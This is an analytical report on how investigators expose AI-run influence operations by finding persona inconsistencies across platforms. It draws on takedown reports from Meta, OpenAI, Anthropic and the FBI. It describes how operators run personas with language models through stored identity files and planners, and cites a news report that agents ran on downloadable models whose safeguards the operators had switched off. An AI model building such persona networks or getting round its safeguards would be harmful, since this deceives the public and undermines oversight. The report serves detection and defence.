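# Cross-platform persona inconsistency as evidence of AI-run influence operations

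## Influence operations, personas and what language models have changed

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and exile movements run such operations, as do marketing firms that sell the service to clients. They do much of this work through personas, invented people who each have a name, a biography, habits and one or more social media accounts. The operator is the person, firm, state agency or software that runs the persona.

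Investigators expose influence operations by showing that a persona does not match its operator. One long-standing method is to look for persona inconsistency, a conflict between what a persona claims and what its accounts show, or between its accounts on different platforms. A classic example is a self-described Texan who posts only during the Moscow working day. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text in nearly any language and voice, and operators now use them to keep personas in character. Networks linked to China and Russia were using AI tools by 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026).

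Organisations that publish on influence operations define them differently. Hanhijärvi, who writes for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats in Helsinki, sets three conditions for information manipulation: a coordinated campaign, false or consciously distorted information, and a political intention to cause harm. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, polices "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning networks of accounts that work together to mislead people through false identities, whatever they post. One Russian network described in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian presidential envoy. Hanhijärvi's second condition would exclude that part of the activity, but Meta's rule covers it. Meta's approach is more useful for studying personas because a persona can be fake even when the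 articles it shares are true.

Most of the public evidence comes from takedown reports, in which a platform or an AI company describes a network it has removed. These reports cover only detected operations.

### A persona on three platforms

Suppose that "Dana Whitlock", a retired school nurse from Columbus, Ohio, has accounts on Facebook, X and Instagram, all with the same name and portrait. An investigator first has to decide that the accounts belong together, a step called account linking. The investigator can then make four comparisons.

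- **Location.** On Facebook Dana has lived in Columbus for forty years. On Instagram a photograph captioned "my street this morning" shows a tram, and Columbus has no trams.
- **Timing.** Her X account is busiest between two and ten in the morning, Ohio time. Her Facebook account is silent in those hours.
- **Style.** The Facebook posts are short and chatty, with American spellings. The X posts are long and contain "whilst" and "colour". Inferring authorship from measurable habits like these is called stylometry.
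- **Account history.** The X account dates from 2017, and its oldest surviving posts discuss Brazilian football in Portuguese.

A real Dana could explain any one of these oddities. She may sleep badly, have grown up in Leeds, or have taken over an account from a Brazilian son-in-law. The value of each oddity as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears in fake personas than in genuine people. Insomnia is common, so odd hours alone have a low ratio. An investigator who ignores this will produce false positives by judging genuine people to be fake.

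### One persona that does not fit, many that fit too well

All four oddities concern a single persona. Investigators also look for coordination signals, which are unusual similarities between supposedly unrelated accounts, such as shared text, timing or links.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traces about 70 fabricated news websites to a French advertising agency, LKM Company. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the output. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The operation was noticeable only when somebody compared the sites, and shared hosting then tied them to one operator.

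*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, Two Six Technologies' study of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X, gives the example of an account that identified itself with the United States while sharing a video that smeared the Armenian prime minister during Armenia's elections. This mismatch is visible from that profile alone, but it is weak evidence of an influence operation, since some Americans do follow Armenian politics.

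Duplicated text and inconsistent personas support different conclusions. Identical posts from two hundred accounts suggest a common operator, but they do not show that the personas are invented, because genuine activists also paste text that a campaign has sent them. A persona whose biography is inconsistent across platforms is probably invented, but the inconsistency gives an investigator little evidence of which other accounts the operator runs.

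Language models also affect the two signals differently. An operator can have a model reword one message for every account, which removes the copied text that used to expose networks. But running many personas from one template adds new regularities. Anthropic describes a Kenyan operator who ordered posts in batches of exactly fifty and, when working for retail brands, asked for a link in every fifth post. Some operators have not reworded their messages at all. In 2026, one network that Meta traced to Ukraine and Bulgaria posted identical narratives from different accounts in very short succession.

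### How a persona runs on a language model

A language model by itself retains nothing between sessions. To give the Dana persona the same grandchildren on Tuesday as on Monday, an operator has to wrap the model in a program that stores that fact and supplies it again.

The first part is a stored identity file containing the persona's age, home town, opinions, pet phrases and past statements. The second is a planner, which controls when the persona posts and which posts by other people it likes, shares or answers. The planner can be a timetable, a set of rules, or the model itself. When the planner calls for a reply, the program sends the model the identity file, some recent history and the post to be answered, and the model returns a comment in Dana's voice. A human may read each comment before it goes out, check a sample once a week, or never look.

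In its first threat report, in 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that it called "influence-as-a-service". The operator ran more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for paying clients. Claude wrote the personas' content and decided whether each account should comment on, like or share a real user's post, based on the persona's politics. Structured persona files kept each persona consistent across both platforms. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their content went viral. The operator seems to have wanted personas that lasted, and repeating moderate opinions over months suited that purpose.

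Operators commonly used stored files by the time of Anthropic's 2026 report. Its investigators found lists of banned words, shared lists of approved sources, and files of doctrine that operators reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. In one operation, which Anthropic linked to the Iranian exile opposition group MEK, several people shared one agent, a model connected to software so that it can carry out tasks on its own. Each workspace kept long-term memory files, so the agent could keep producing material without a person directing every session. People remained in charge, with a committee approving output and drafts going from correctors to managers. The same operators had the agent read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations in that activist's name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking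 to an AI-assisted account.

### Meliorator, before the models took over the planning

The division into identity, planner and text is older than these cases. The US Justice Department (2024) announced on 9 July 2024 that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X that belonged to a Russian bot farm. The state broadcaster RT had developed the farm, and the Federal Security Service, Russia's domestic intelligence agency, had operated it. X voluntarily suspended the remaining accounts.

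The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), written jointly by American, Dutch and Canadian agencies, describes software that RT had access to as early as 2022. Meliorator's control panel had one tab for "souls", which were stored false identities, and another for "thoughts", which were preset actions or scenarios such as liking, reposting or commenting. To create a soul, the user chose an archetype, and the software filled in a matching location, political ideology and biography, then registered the account. The user could assign a thought to one soul or to a whole group.

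Meliorator produced three types of bot. Some had full profiles with AI-generated photographs and did most of the posting. Others had almost empty profiles and mainly liked existing posts. The third type had personas built from data collected by a web crawler and other repositories, instead of personas invented by AI. These bots showed no trace of AI and built up activity and followers, and in 2024 the FBI and its partners judged them the most convincing.

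Two details show how much the practice has since changed. The developers' scenarios were fixed in advance, and the advisory does not mention a language model that decides what a persona does next. The bots could also receive and answer direct messages but generally did not, because a conversation would have required replies in real time. Two years later, the operators who impersonated the Iranian activist were able to reply in real time.

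As of June 2024, Meliorator worked only on X, but its code contained references to Facebook and Instagram, which the agencies took as a sign of planned expansion. If it had expanded, one persona might have posted on all three platforms, and the comparisons in Dana's case would have applied to that persona.

### Degrees of automation

Officials and journalists call all of this "AI-enabled", which hides large differences in what the machine does. In the least automated operations, people use a chatbot as a writing aid. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group, probably in China, that asked ChatGPT in Chinese for posts by invented Americans of various backgrounds; the posts then appeared on several platforms. Such personas are AI-written, because the model supplies only the words. A persona is AI-run when a language model decides its posts, replies or timing, with varying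 degrees of human supervision. In the most automated campaigns, agents also open the accounts. The main source on those campaigns is *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, *New York Times*, 18 September 2026).

| What the machine does | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts text, translates, makes pictures | Run the accounts, choose the moment, post | China-origin network using ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
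| Creates profiles and carries out preset actions | Choose archetypes, write scenarios | Meliorator (FBI) |
| Writes a fitting comment for each post and publishes it automatically | Set up the clusters and pick which accounts to boost | Israeli for-hire network (Meta) |
| Also decides whether to reply, like or share | Set goals, serve clients, review | The 100-persona service of 2025 (Anthropic) |
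| Also opens the accounts and coordinates them | Set the aim and launch the agents | Campaigns of 2026 (Frenkel and colleagues) |

The Israeli network in the middle of the table had 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Its operators used a method they called "Mother-Child", in which clusters of simple automated accounts mass-produced relevant comments under the posts of a few main accounts to make those main accounts look popular.

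More automation has not meant more reach. Researchers rate reach on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Category One means the content stayed within one community on one platform. Anthropic gave Category Two to an Istanbul company's platform that managed about a thousand fake accounts and targeted Malaysian voters. It gave Category Four to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic in which one man used Claude to help write scripts for a radio station with a real audience.

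### Do agents already open the accounts?

Frenkel and colleagues reported, citing unnamed US officials and security researchers, that Iran, China and groups in Israel had released hundreds of agents that opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, and in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards. Officials called the campaigns crude, attributing the Chinese and Iranian ones to the two states and tracing the two Israeli ones to private companies.

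The strongest evidence comes from the Israeli case. According to the *Times* report, a Tel Aviv firm called IntelEye used agents to create thousands of accounts on the four platforms. The accounts replied to posts about Israel's coming election and both supported and opposed Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the same story, adds the company's reply. Its co-founder Maor Sellek called the activity a safety experiment on how people could abuse poorly protected models, and conceded that the firm should have told the platforms. Meta said it had detected and removed most of the accounts. Because IntelEye admitted the conduct and Meta confirmed it, there is little doubt that agents can do this. If Sellek's explanation is true, though, an experiment on unsuspecting users is poor evidence of what propagandists do.

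The Iranian case is weaker. The *Times* reported that AI-created accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, tagged journalists and politicians, spread anti-Republican memes and gathered nearly 80,000 followers. Meta's report describes a similar Iranian network with about 79,400 followers, so the two are very probably the same, although neither source makes the connection. Meta counted 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, wrote that some of the content was AI-generated, and did not mention agents. A handful of people could run 35 accounts by hand. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes the tactics as "not especially novel" and the size of the following as striking. US officials may know of accounts elsewhere, or of software, that Meta did not describe. The published evidence shows that the Iranian personas were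 AI-assisted, but not whether agents ran them.

The *Times* also makes the trend look more autonomous than Meta did by leaving out the end of a quotation. It quotes Meta describing automated systems that distribute content "with minimal human intervention", but Meta's sentence continues "per unit of output". The full phrase could describe a dozen employees overseeing a million comments as well as a campaign that nobody watches.

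Two Six Technologies, an American defence and security contractor, reached a less alarming conclusion from data. Its analysts trained machine learning models to find inauthentic accounts on X that promote pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material, and compared 2024, 2025 and 2026. They counted an account as inauthentic if it shared such material, had no open affiliation with either government, and either posted automatically or appeared to belong to someone other than the person it claimed to represent. They did not attribute the accounts to either government.

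The inauthentic accounts' post volume fell by half over the period, and the length of their original posts did not change significantly. The number of active accounts ranged from 5,000 to 11,000 for each country, without a major rise. The analysts concluded that operators are not widely using agents to create accounts, possibly because they lack the skill or because X's defences are good enough to stop them. Operators instead reuse old accounts for new campaigns.

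Pro-Russian accounts used a median of two languages in 2024 and six in 2026, which the analysts say is probably due to AI translation. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. Both groups posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian accounts now go silent for a long stretch each day, as a person who sleeps would. This matters for Dana's timing, since the lack of a nightly break was one of the easier things to check.

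Few people noticed the improvement. The typical account drew one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year, each with tens of thousands of followers. They averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post and wrote much of what the rest of the network passed on.

The reliability of such counts depends on the detection models' precision, the share of flagged accounts that are inauthentic, and their recall, the share of inauthentic accounts that they flag. Two Six reports average precision of 86% and average recall of 83% across its models. In a sample with 1,000 inauthentic accounts, models with those averages would flag 830 and miss 170. The 830 would make up 86% of about 965 flagged accounts, leaving about 135 false positives. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of inauthentic accounts in the population. Where fakes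 are rarer, false positives would make up a larger share of the accounts the same models flag. Analysts can measure recall only against inauthentic accounts they already know about, so the measurement excludes personas that have fooled all of them.

The study and the *Times* article contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Two Six looked at one platform and two countries' causes, so it did not cover Iran or the Israeli firms. It also left out accounts that post only about another country's politics and short-lived accounts made for a single narrative, and agents could produce either kind. A few hundred agent-made accounts would be hard to notice in a total that swings by thousands. A steady total also does not prove that nobody is creating accounts in bulk, because X may be deleting them as fast as they appear. The study does support the conclusion that, as of 2026, the usual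 pro-Russian or pro-Chinese persona on X is an old account with better pictures and more languages, and that agents that build whole networks are a recent and still clumsy exception.

### What the model reaches

Operators can now build thorough personas. Meta uses the term "full-stack synthetic personas" for accounts in which AI supplies everything the public sees. Its main example is a Russian network that invented the "International Burke Institute", supposedly an Israeli think tank. The network gave the institute's fictitious analysts and former officials AI-generated portraits, matching face-to-camera videos and biographies, and put research papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. Another Russian network introduced "Ani, 25", who supposedly divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan, and its AI-generated videos matched the faces in the profile photographs. Meta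 notes that managing personas like these used to take a lot of manual work.

A model can therefore keep a persona's language, tone, backstory and, increasingly, face consistent, provided the operator stores these traits and supplies them each time. It does not determine which country a connection comes from, when someone registered an account, which server hosts a website or which card paid for an advertisement. Meta's investigators say they identified every network in their 2026 report through behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts, which they consider "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI", though their evidence covers only the networks they found.

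Operators manipulate these outside traits too. The Iranian network connected only through American and Canadian IP addresses. A Russian one registered its accounts with phone numbers that matched its personas' supposed locations, and Meliorator gave each bot an IP address to fit its claimed home. Operators also reuse old accounts, or buy them and "warm them up" before use; a better language model does not make an account older. These are ordinary technical measures that take money and attention for every account.

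Dana's four oddities fall on both sides of this line. Her spelling is now easy to fix. Her claim to live in Columbus is text, while the origin of her connection is infrastructure. Her posting hours depend on the planner, which may or may not be a language model. Her account's Portuguese history predates anything a model wrote for her. Each comparison therefore raises the questions of whether it still catches a persona whose language, tone and backstory all agree, and how much of its strength as evidence comes from network origin, account age and infrastructure, which better writing can't change.

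## What each investigator can see, and what a single platform misses

Facebook's staff can see which country "Dana Whitlock" logs in from on Facebook, and X's staff can see the same for her X account, but neither can see the other's records. An outside researcher can read all her public profiles side by side but has no login records. If a language model writes her posts, the company that runs the model may have her whole biography in a prompt without knowing which accounts publish the results. An investigator's access therefore determines which of the four comparisons (location, timing, style and account history) are possible, and how good the evidence for each will be.

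### Four vantage points

Social platforms hold the best technical evidence. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta, who used to analyse influence networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, lists IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection), login patterns, device information and connections among accounts as signals that platforms have and outsiders lack. With these records, platform staff can check a claimed home town against the places an account connects from, see when the operator is logged in as well as when posts appear, and find out when and how the account was registered. They can also compare writing style across accounts on their own service. But the records are often not enough to identify who is responsible. DiResta notes that they might convince Twitter, as X was then called, that a network worked from China without showing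 who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it.

AI companies see an operation earlier. Investigators at Anthropic may come across a campaign while its operators are still planning it. They can watch the operators at work, but they lose sight of the campaign once it goes live. In one case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), users drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, the mainland standard, rather than the Traditional characters used in Hong Kong. They also kept mainland business hours, but these fit Hong Kong equally well because the two places share a time zone. The choice of characters is better evidence, though many mainlanders work in Hong Kong. Recipients of the finished English emails could not have made either comparison.

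An AI company can also discover that apparently unrelated posts have one source. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram channel, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI's investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One tweet drew more than 150,000 views and another drew 57. Because each tweet had a different text, a search for copied posts on X would probably not have linked the six accounts. OpenAI could not establish how the tweets reached those accounts.

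Outside researchers can make all four comparisons on as many platforms as they have time for, but only with public material. They can see the location a profile gives, when its posts appear, how they are written and which old posts remain. On some platforms they can also find the joining date. OpenAI's investigators, who are outsiders when they look beyond their own logs, used a free online tool to find five Bluesky accounts that impersonated the Chinese dissident Hui Bo and had all joined on 5 December 2024. X now shows the public a country label for each account. But when a platform removes a network, the public evidence disappears unless someone has kept a copy.

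Governments can compel others to hand over records. In the Meliorator case, the agencies searched the bot farm's X accounts and studied its software. Because a court order can reach several companies, a government may get the widest technical view of any investigator. But its agents first have to know which accounts to ask about, and they publish only part of what they learn.

| Investigator | Location | Timing | Style | Account history |
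|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social platform | Connections and devices, set against the profile | Logins and posts on its own service | Posts on its own service | Registration details, earlier names |
| AI company | Prompt language and connection, set against the identity requested | The operator's working hours | Prompts and drafts before publication | Almost nothing, unless the operator describes the accounts |
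| Outside researcher | Public claims, photographs and labels, on any platform | Public posts, on any platform | Public posts, on any platform | Joining dates and surviving posts |
| Government | Records from any company within its legal reach | The same records | Contents of the accounts it searches | Registration records from several companies |

### Doppelganger and Undercut on four platforms

Two Russian operations ran side by side, and the same campaign looked different on each platform. Doppelganger imitates the websites of news organisations such as *Le Parisien* and *Welt*, while Operation Undercut spreads similar messages through AI-edited videos and images. *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content*, published in February 2025 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, covers both operations in nine languages on X, TikTok and the meme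 sites 9gag and America's Best Pics and Videos.

| Where | What DFRLab counted | Removed by late February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| X, posts with four captioned images | 9,184 accounts, 10,066 posts | 95% of accounts |
| X, posts with one image or video | 942 accounts, 2,189 posts | 73% of accounts |
| TikTok | 24 accounts, 1,057 videos, 8.2 million views | All but two accounts |
| America's Best Pics and Videos | 4,029 posts under three hashtags that carried the campaign's videos | No figure |

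On X the campaign looked huge and ineffective. Its four-image accounts averaged barely more than one post each, and DFRLab found no four-image post with notable authentic engagement. An account with one post shows hardly any persona, so comparing its biography with its habits would reveal little. TikTok's staff would have seen two dozen accounts with about 44 videos each and millions of views, although identical Russian comments under unrelated videos suggest the network inflated some of its own numbers.

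Some evidence existed on only one site. A Polish-dubbed video on America's Best Pics and Videos briefly showed the screen of someone using X in Russian. When the operators later posted on other platforms, they blurred that part of the picture. Investigators at X or TikTok who looked only at their own service would have missed the slip.

Other evidence was stronger when the researchers compared platforms. The TikTok network published nothing from 29 December to 8 January, and posts on America's Best Pics and Videos stopped from 30 December to 7 January. Both gaps match the Russian New Year and Orthodox Christmas holidays. Nearly identical gaps on two sites point to one workforce, whereas a gap on one site could be chance or a technical fault.

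X could have noticed on its own that nine accounts posting in German had posted in Turkish, Polish, Russian and Ukrainian until the autumn of 2024, much as Dana's X account once posted in Portuguese. An account's history can expose it even when nobody knows of its counterparts on other platforms.

### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026 X announced its first public takedown in years. Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* quotes X's Global Government Affairs account: "We identified a bot farm of approximately 200,000 accounts." X said it suspected the accounts were Chinese. Of these, 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy, claiming that data centres raise household electricity bills and strain the grid. X called the debate legitimate but objected to the accounts being inauthentic.

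X did not publish the accounts, their reach, its grounds for linking them to China or any description of the other 199,800, as TechRadar noted in *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. X said it suspends accounts that break its authenticity policy, but did not say how many of the 200,000 it had suspended or when.

TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson University took an obscure hashtag from the screenshots in X's announcement and searched for it in a Clemson archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it, so X had probably dealt with these accounts months before it announced the discovery. Linvill concluded that no real people had seen the posts. His search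 covers only accounts that used one hashtag, which may be fewer than a third of the 200, so it provides little evidence about the audience of the others and none about the rest of the bot farm.

The same campaign had already appeared in OpenAI's June report, as the case of invented Americans whose operators prompted in Chinese. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) adds evidence that X could not have collected from its own service. The operators seemed to work for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They used ChatGPT to edit internal work reports, including one about Facebook that stressed the need for trustworthy personas with a daily life. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, and had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber that encouraged a former Chinese police officer to speak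 about failures of American policy. X, however, could count accounts that never appeared in any prompt.

The two announcements came nearly three months apart. DiResta finds the delay remarkable, because in earlier years the companies would have talked to each other about such a network. Both companies also have a commercial interest in data centres, and Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every study he had seen of Chinese propaganda on the subject came from a large technology company. This is a good reason for outsiders to check the evidence. Linvill could do so only because Clemson had kept the posts.

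### From a prompt to four platforms

The operation against Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, began for investigators with a text that its operators never meant to publish. In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help in planning a campaign to discredit her. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user's plan had six parts:

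- posting and amplifying negative comments about Takaichi;
- attacking her position on immigration, partly through complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents;
- stirring up discontent over the cost of living, with fake accounts and local internet users;
- accusing her of far-right leanings;
- directing anger at American tariffs;
- spreading favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

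ChatGPT refused. At the end of October the same user returned and asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. Five of the six themes remained, with Inner Mongolia dropped. The user reported that the team had approached Japanese influencers and launched hashtags, one of which translates as "right-wing symbiont".

OpenAI's investigators searched the open internet for that phrase and found it in small quantities, from late October onwards, on X, on the blogging service Blogspot and on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists. The Blogspot account was created that month. One Pixiv user had posted five cartoons, all on 27 October, and four were labelled as AI-generated. OpenAI judged that its own models had not made them. The investigators also found a YouTube channel that opened on 27 October and uploaded the same video of Takaichi three times.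 The first copy had an English title, the second used the hashtag, and the third used a more idiomatic Japanese version of it. Other accounts began using that version in November, with the same memes. By the end of November, none of the three copies had more than four views.

An X account then linked the campaign to an older one. On 19 November it posted five tweets with the original hashtag. Its only earlier activity was a burst of nine replies in January 2025 that insulted Li Ying, a Chinese dissident better known as "Teacher Li", and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. It would be odd for an ordinary user to post only about a Japanese prime minister, a Chinese dissident and a human-rights group, but only someone who already had a reason to open the profile would notice.

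The hashtag is the strongest link between the prompts and the public posts. It was rare and less natural in Japanese than the later version, so a genuine Japanese critic was unlikely to have invented it independently in the same fortnight. The dates of the accounts and the matching themes support the connection. But anyone could have copied the hashtag after seeing it, so a single late post is weaker evidence than the October accounts. OpenAI also noted that Spamouflage, a long-running operation that Meta has attributed to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, had used Blogspot and Pixiv.

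Each platform alone had little evidence. A Pixiv moderator would have seen an artist with five political cartoons, and a YouTube moderator a channel that nobody watched. The user claimed that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so their staff or automated systems may well have caught most of the operation as ordinary spam. OpenAI could not see those accounts or the model that made the cartoons. The user's reports mentioned Chinese models that the teams ran on their own machines, where no AI company can monitor their use.

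OpenAI could not check many of the user's other claims. The teams said they had provoked Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies, until X restricted his account. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted the account and that lookalike accounts filled the search results, but only X could check whether the complaints existed and who sent them. In another update, the user reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms and said fewer than 150 of the posts had received over 300 shares or comments. Operators who write to impress their superiors have reason to exaggerate, so this admission of failure is more believable than the claims of success.

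### "Unheard Voice" and the takedown datasets

For some years, platforms gave outsiders part of their evidence after a takedown. In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts and gave portions of the data to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Using the combined data, the two groups' report, *Unheard Voice* (2022), describes a series of covert campaigns over almost five years that promoted the interests of the United States and its allies in the Middle East and Central Asia.

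The researchers followed the accounts from Twitter, Facebook and Instagram to five further platforms. In the Central Asian part of the network, fake personas posing as residents of Europe and Central Asia acted as administrators of ten sham news outlets. After Twitter, Facebook and Instagram suspended the accounts and YouTube suspended most of those it hosted, the personas stayed active on Telegram and the Russian networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki, where the researchers could still observe them.

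Neither company shared the technical details of its investigation, which limited what the researchers could learn from combining the data. Meta gave the country of origin as the United States, and Twitter named the United States and Great Britain, but Facebook publicly listed the administrators of four pages as located in France. Without login records, the researchers could not explain the discrepancy. They also could not say how the covert accounts related to an openly American messaging programme in the same Twitter data. DiResta (2026) now describes the operations as linked to the Pentagon in *Fewer Bots, More Ads*.

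The case is also a reason to be cautious about relying on governments as investigators, since the US government was in a poor position to expose this network. The network's tweets received an average of just 0.49 likes, and only 19% of its covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers.

Twitter continued the practice until Elon Musk bought it. On 26 October 2022, the day before the sale, it released six datasets on Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. The researchers could then report that 84% of the tweets (592,333 of 705,864) had received no likes, but nobody can make that calculation for the bot farm of August 2026.

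### How evidence travels now

Investigators still pass leads to one another. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator of the fifty-post batches after OpenAI reported a returning offender on its own service, and it found the Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. Anthropic also sent other companies identifiers from most of its cases so they could look for matching accounts.

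A lead is useless unless the recipient acts on it. In November 2023 Meta published the names of 90 X accounts that belonged to networks it had just removed. Some of the networks' Facebook posts had contained "RT", Twitter's abbreviation for a repost, apparently because the operators had copied them from Twitter without editing. *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that X had removed four of the 90 accounts by 16 February 2024, when the *Washington Post* wrote about the rest. X suspended 81 more about twelve days later, and five were still active in late April. Researchers meanwhile found 21 further accounts that seemed to belong to the Chinese network. Nine of the 85 Chinese accounts on Meta's list claimed to live in Nashville, Arkansas, a town of just over 4,000 people. The Stanford researchers acknowledge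 that X may have disagreed with Meta's findings or been unable to confirm them, but DiResta cites reporting that X had by then largely withdrawn from information sharing between companies.

Outsiders' access has narrowed too. X ended free use of its data interface in 2023. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which had supplied the follower histories in "Unheard Voice", and replaced it with a library open only to approved researchers. DFRLab obtained X data for its Doppelganger study through Meltwater, a commercial media-monitoring company. Researchers with money can still collect public posts in bulk, but others often have to search by hand. This limits the use of statistical methods that look for coordination across platforms, because they need bulk data from each one.

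The main new source of access for researchers is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to share data with them by two routes. For public data, researchers apply directly to the platform. For non-public data, they must first obtain "vetted researcher" status from a national regulator, as Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The European Commission (2025) requires applicants for that status to belong to a research institution, study "systemic risks" or platforms' measures against them, and publish their results free of charge.

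The second route could in principle give a university team the login and device evidence that only platforms now hold. It opened in October 2025, and national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission. A Commission official said the next day that no researcher had yet obtained access, as Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that applicants may live anywhere but their research must concern risks in the EU. A study of the campaign against Takaichi would therefore struggle to qualify.

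Two of the US bodies that connected these vantage points no longer operate. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda and passed tips to researchers, lost its funding, and the Stanford Internet Observatory closed after a political campaign against it. The Justice Department also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. DiResta worked at the Observatory and is a party to this dispute, but the closures are not in doubt. There are signs of a partial reversal in late 2026. Soon after X's announcement, which a senior State Department official welcomed, a contractor for the department advertised for researchers to map bot networks and analyse foreign influence campaigns.

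### Why some people want the data kept apart

Critics of the old arrangements object that these could put pressure on speech. Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, accuses the Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election, when it sent tips to a research partnership that Stanford helped to run. DiResta replies that the partnership received 15 relevant tips and thought nine worth passing to a platform, and that none included a request to remove anyone. The charge looks weak on those figures. The underlying worry is still reasonable, because a platform may find it hard to treat a government's tip as mere information, and the public cannot judge how officials use a private channel.

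Privacy is the stronger objection. Joining accounts across platforms and comparing claimed with actual location exposes Dana, but it also exposes a dissident who keeps a second account under another name. Anthropic banned a customer who was building a commercial surveillance platform. The customer fed Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. An Iranian unit used Claude to go through hundreds of thousands of posts and pick 39 opposition accounts to monitor. These customers worked mainly from what people had posted. Pooled login records would be far more useful to them, and the people who hold such records are themselves targets. American prosecutors have accused Chinese officers of recruiting a security engineer at a Western communications company.

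Channels for reporting accounts can also be abused. The Chinese user in the Takaichi case described false complaints backed by AI-generated screenshots. The user also described how officials tried to make a platform remove a dissident's account by using a forged American court document. A company that acts on outside leads without checking them would help such operators get accounts removed.

But separation between platforms has left some fake personas in place. X kept the accounts Meta named, and the Central Asian outlets kept operating on Telegram. Secrecy also makes a number published without details easier to misuse politically. DiResta warns that politicians could inflate 200 posting accounts to 200,000 and use that figure to dismiss Americans who really do oppose data centres. In a University of Pennsylvania survey from August 2026, 61% of respondents opposed new data centres in their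 area.

The two sides conflict less over some kinds of data than others. Hashtags, web domains and the names of suspected accounts are already public, and companies can exchange them without revealing where anyone lives. Posts from removed accounts carry more risk, because a takedown may include genuine people, whose words would then reach strangers labelled as foreign propaganda. Login and device records carry the most risk. Article 40 addresses that risk through vetting, and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, promises safeguards for users' privacy and companies' business interests. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* questions whether regulators have sufficient means to reject applications that raise concerns. Until vetted access works, outsiders testing a platform's finding must usually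 start from a name, picture or phrase that appears in more than one place.

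## Deciding that accounts on different platforms are one persona

The four comparisons in Dana Whitlock's case assume that one operator presents her Facebook, X and Instagram accounts as the same woman. If the X account belongs to some other Dana Whitlock, its Portuguese football posts are not an inconsistency. Evidence that accounts are linked ranges from nearly conclusive to almost worthless.

### Evidence for a link, strongest first

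Mutual links are the best evidence an outsider can get that two accounts present the same persona. If a Facebook page links to an X profile and that profile links back, whoever runs one almost certainly runs the other or cooperates with its owner. A one-way link is much weaker evidence, because anyone can put a stranger's address in a profile.

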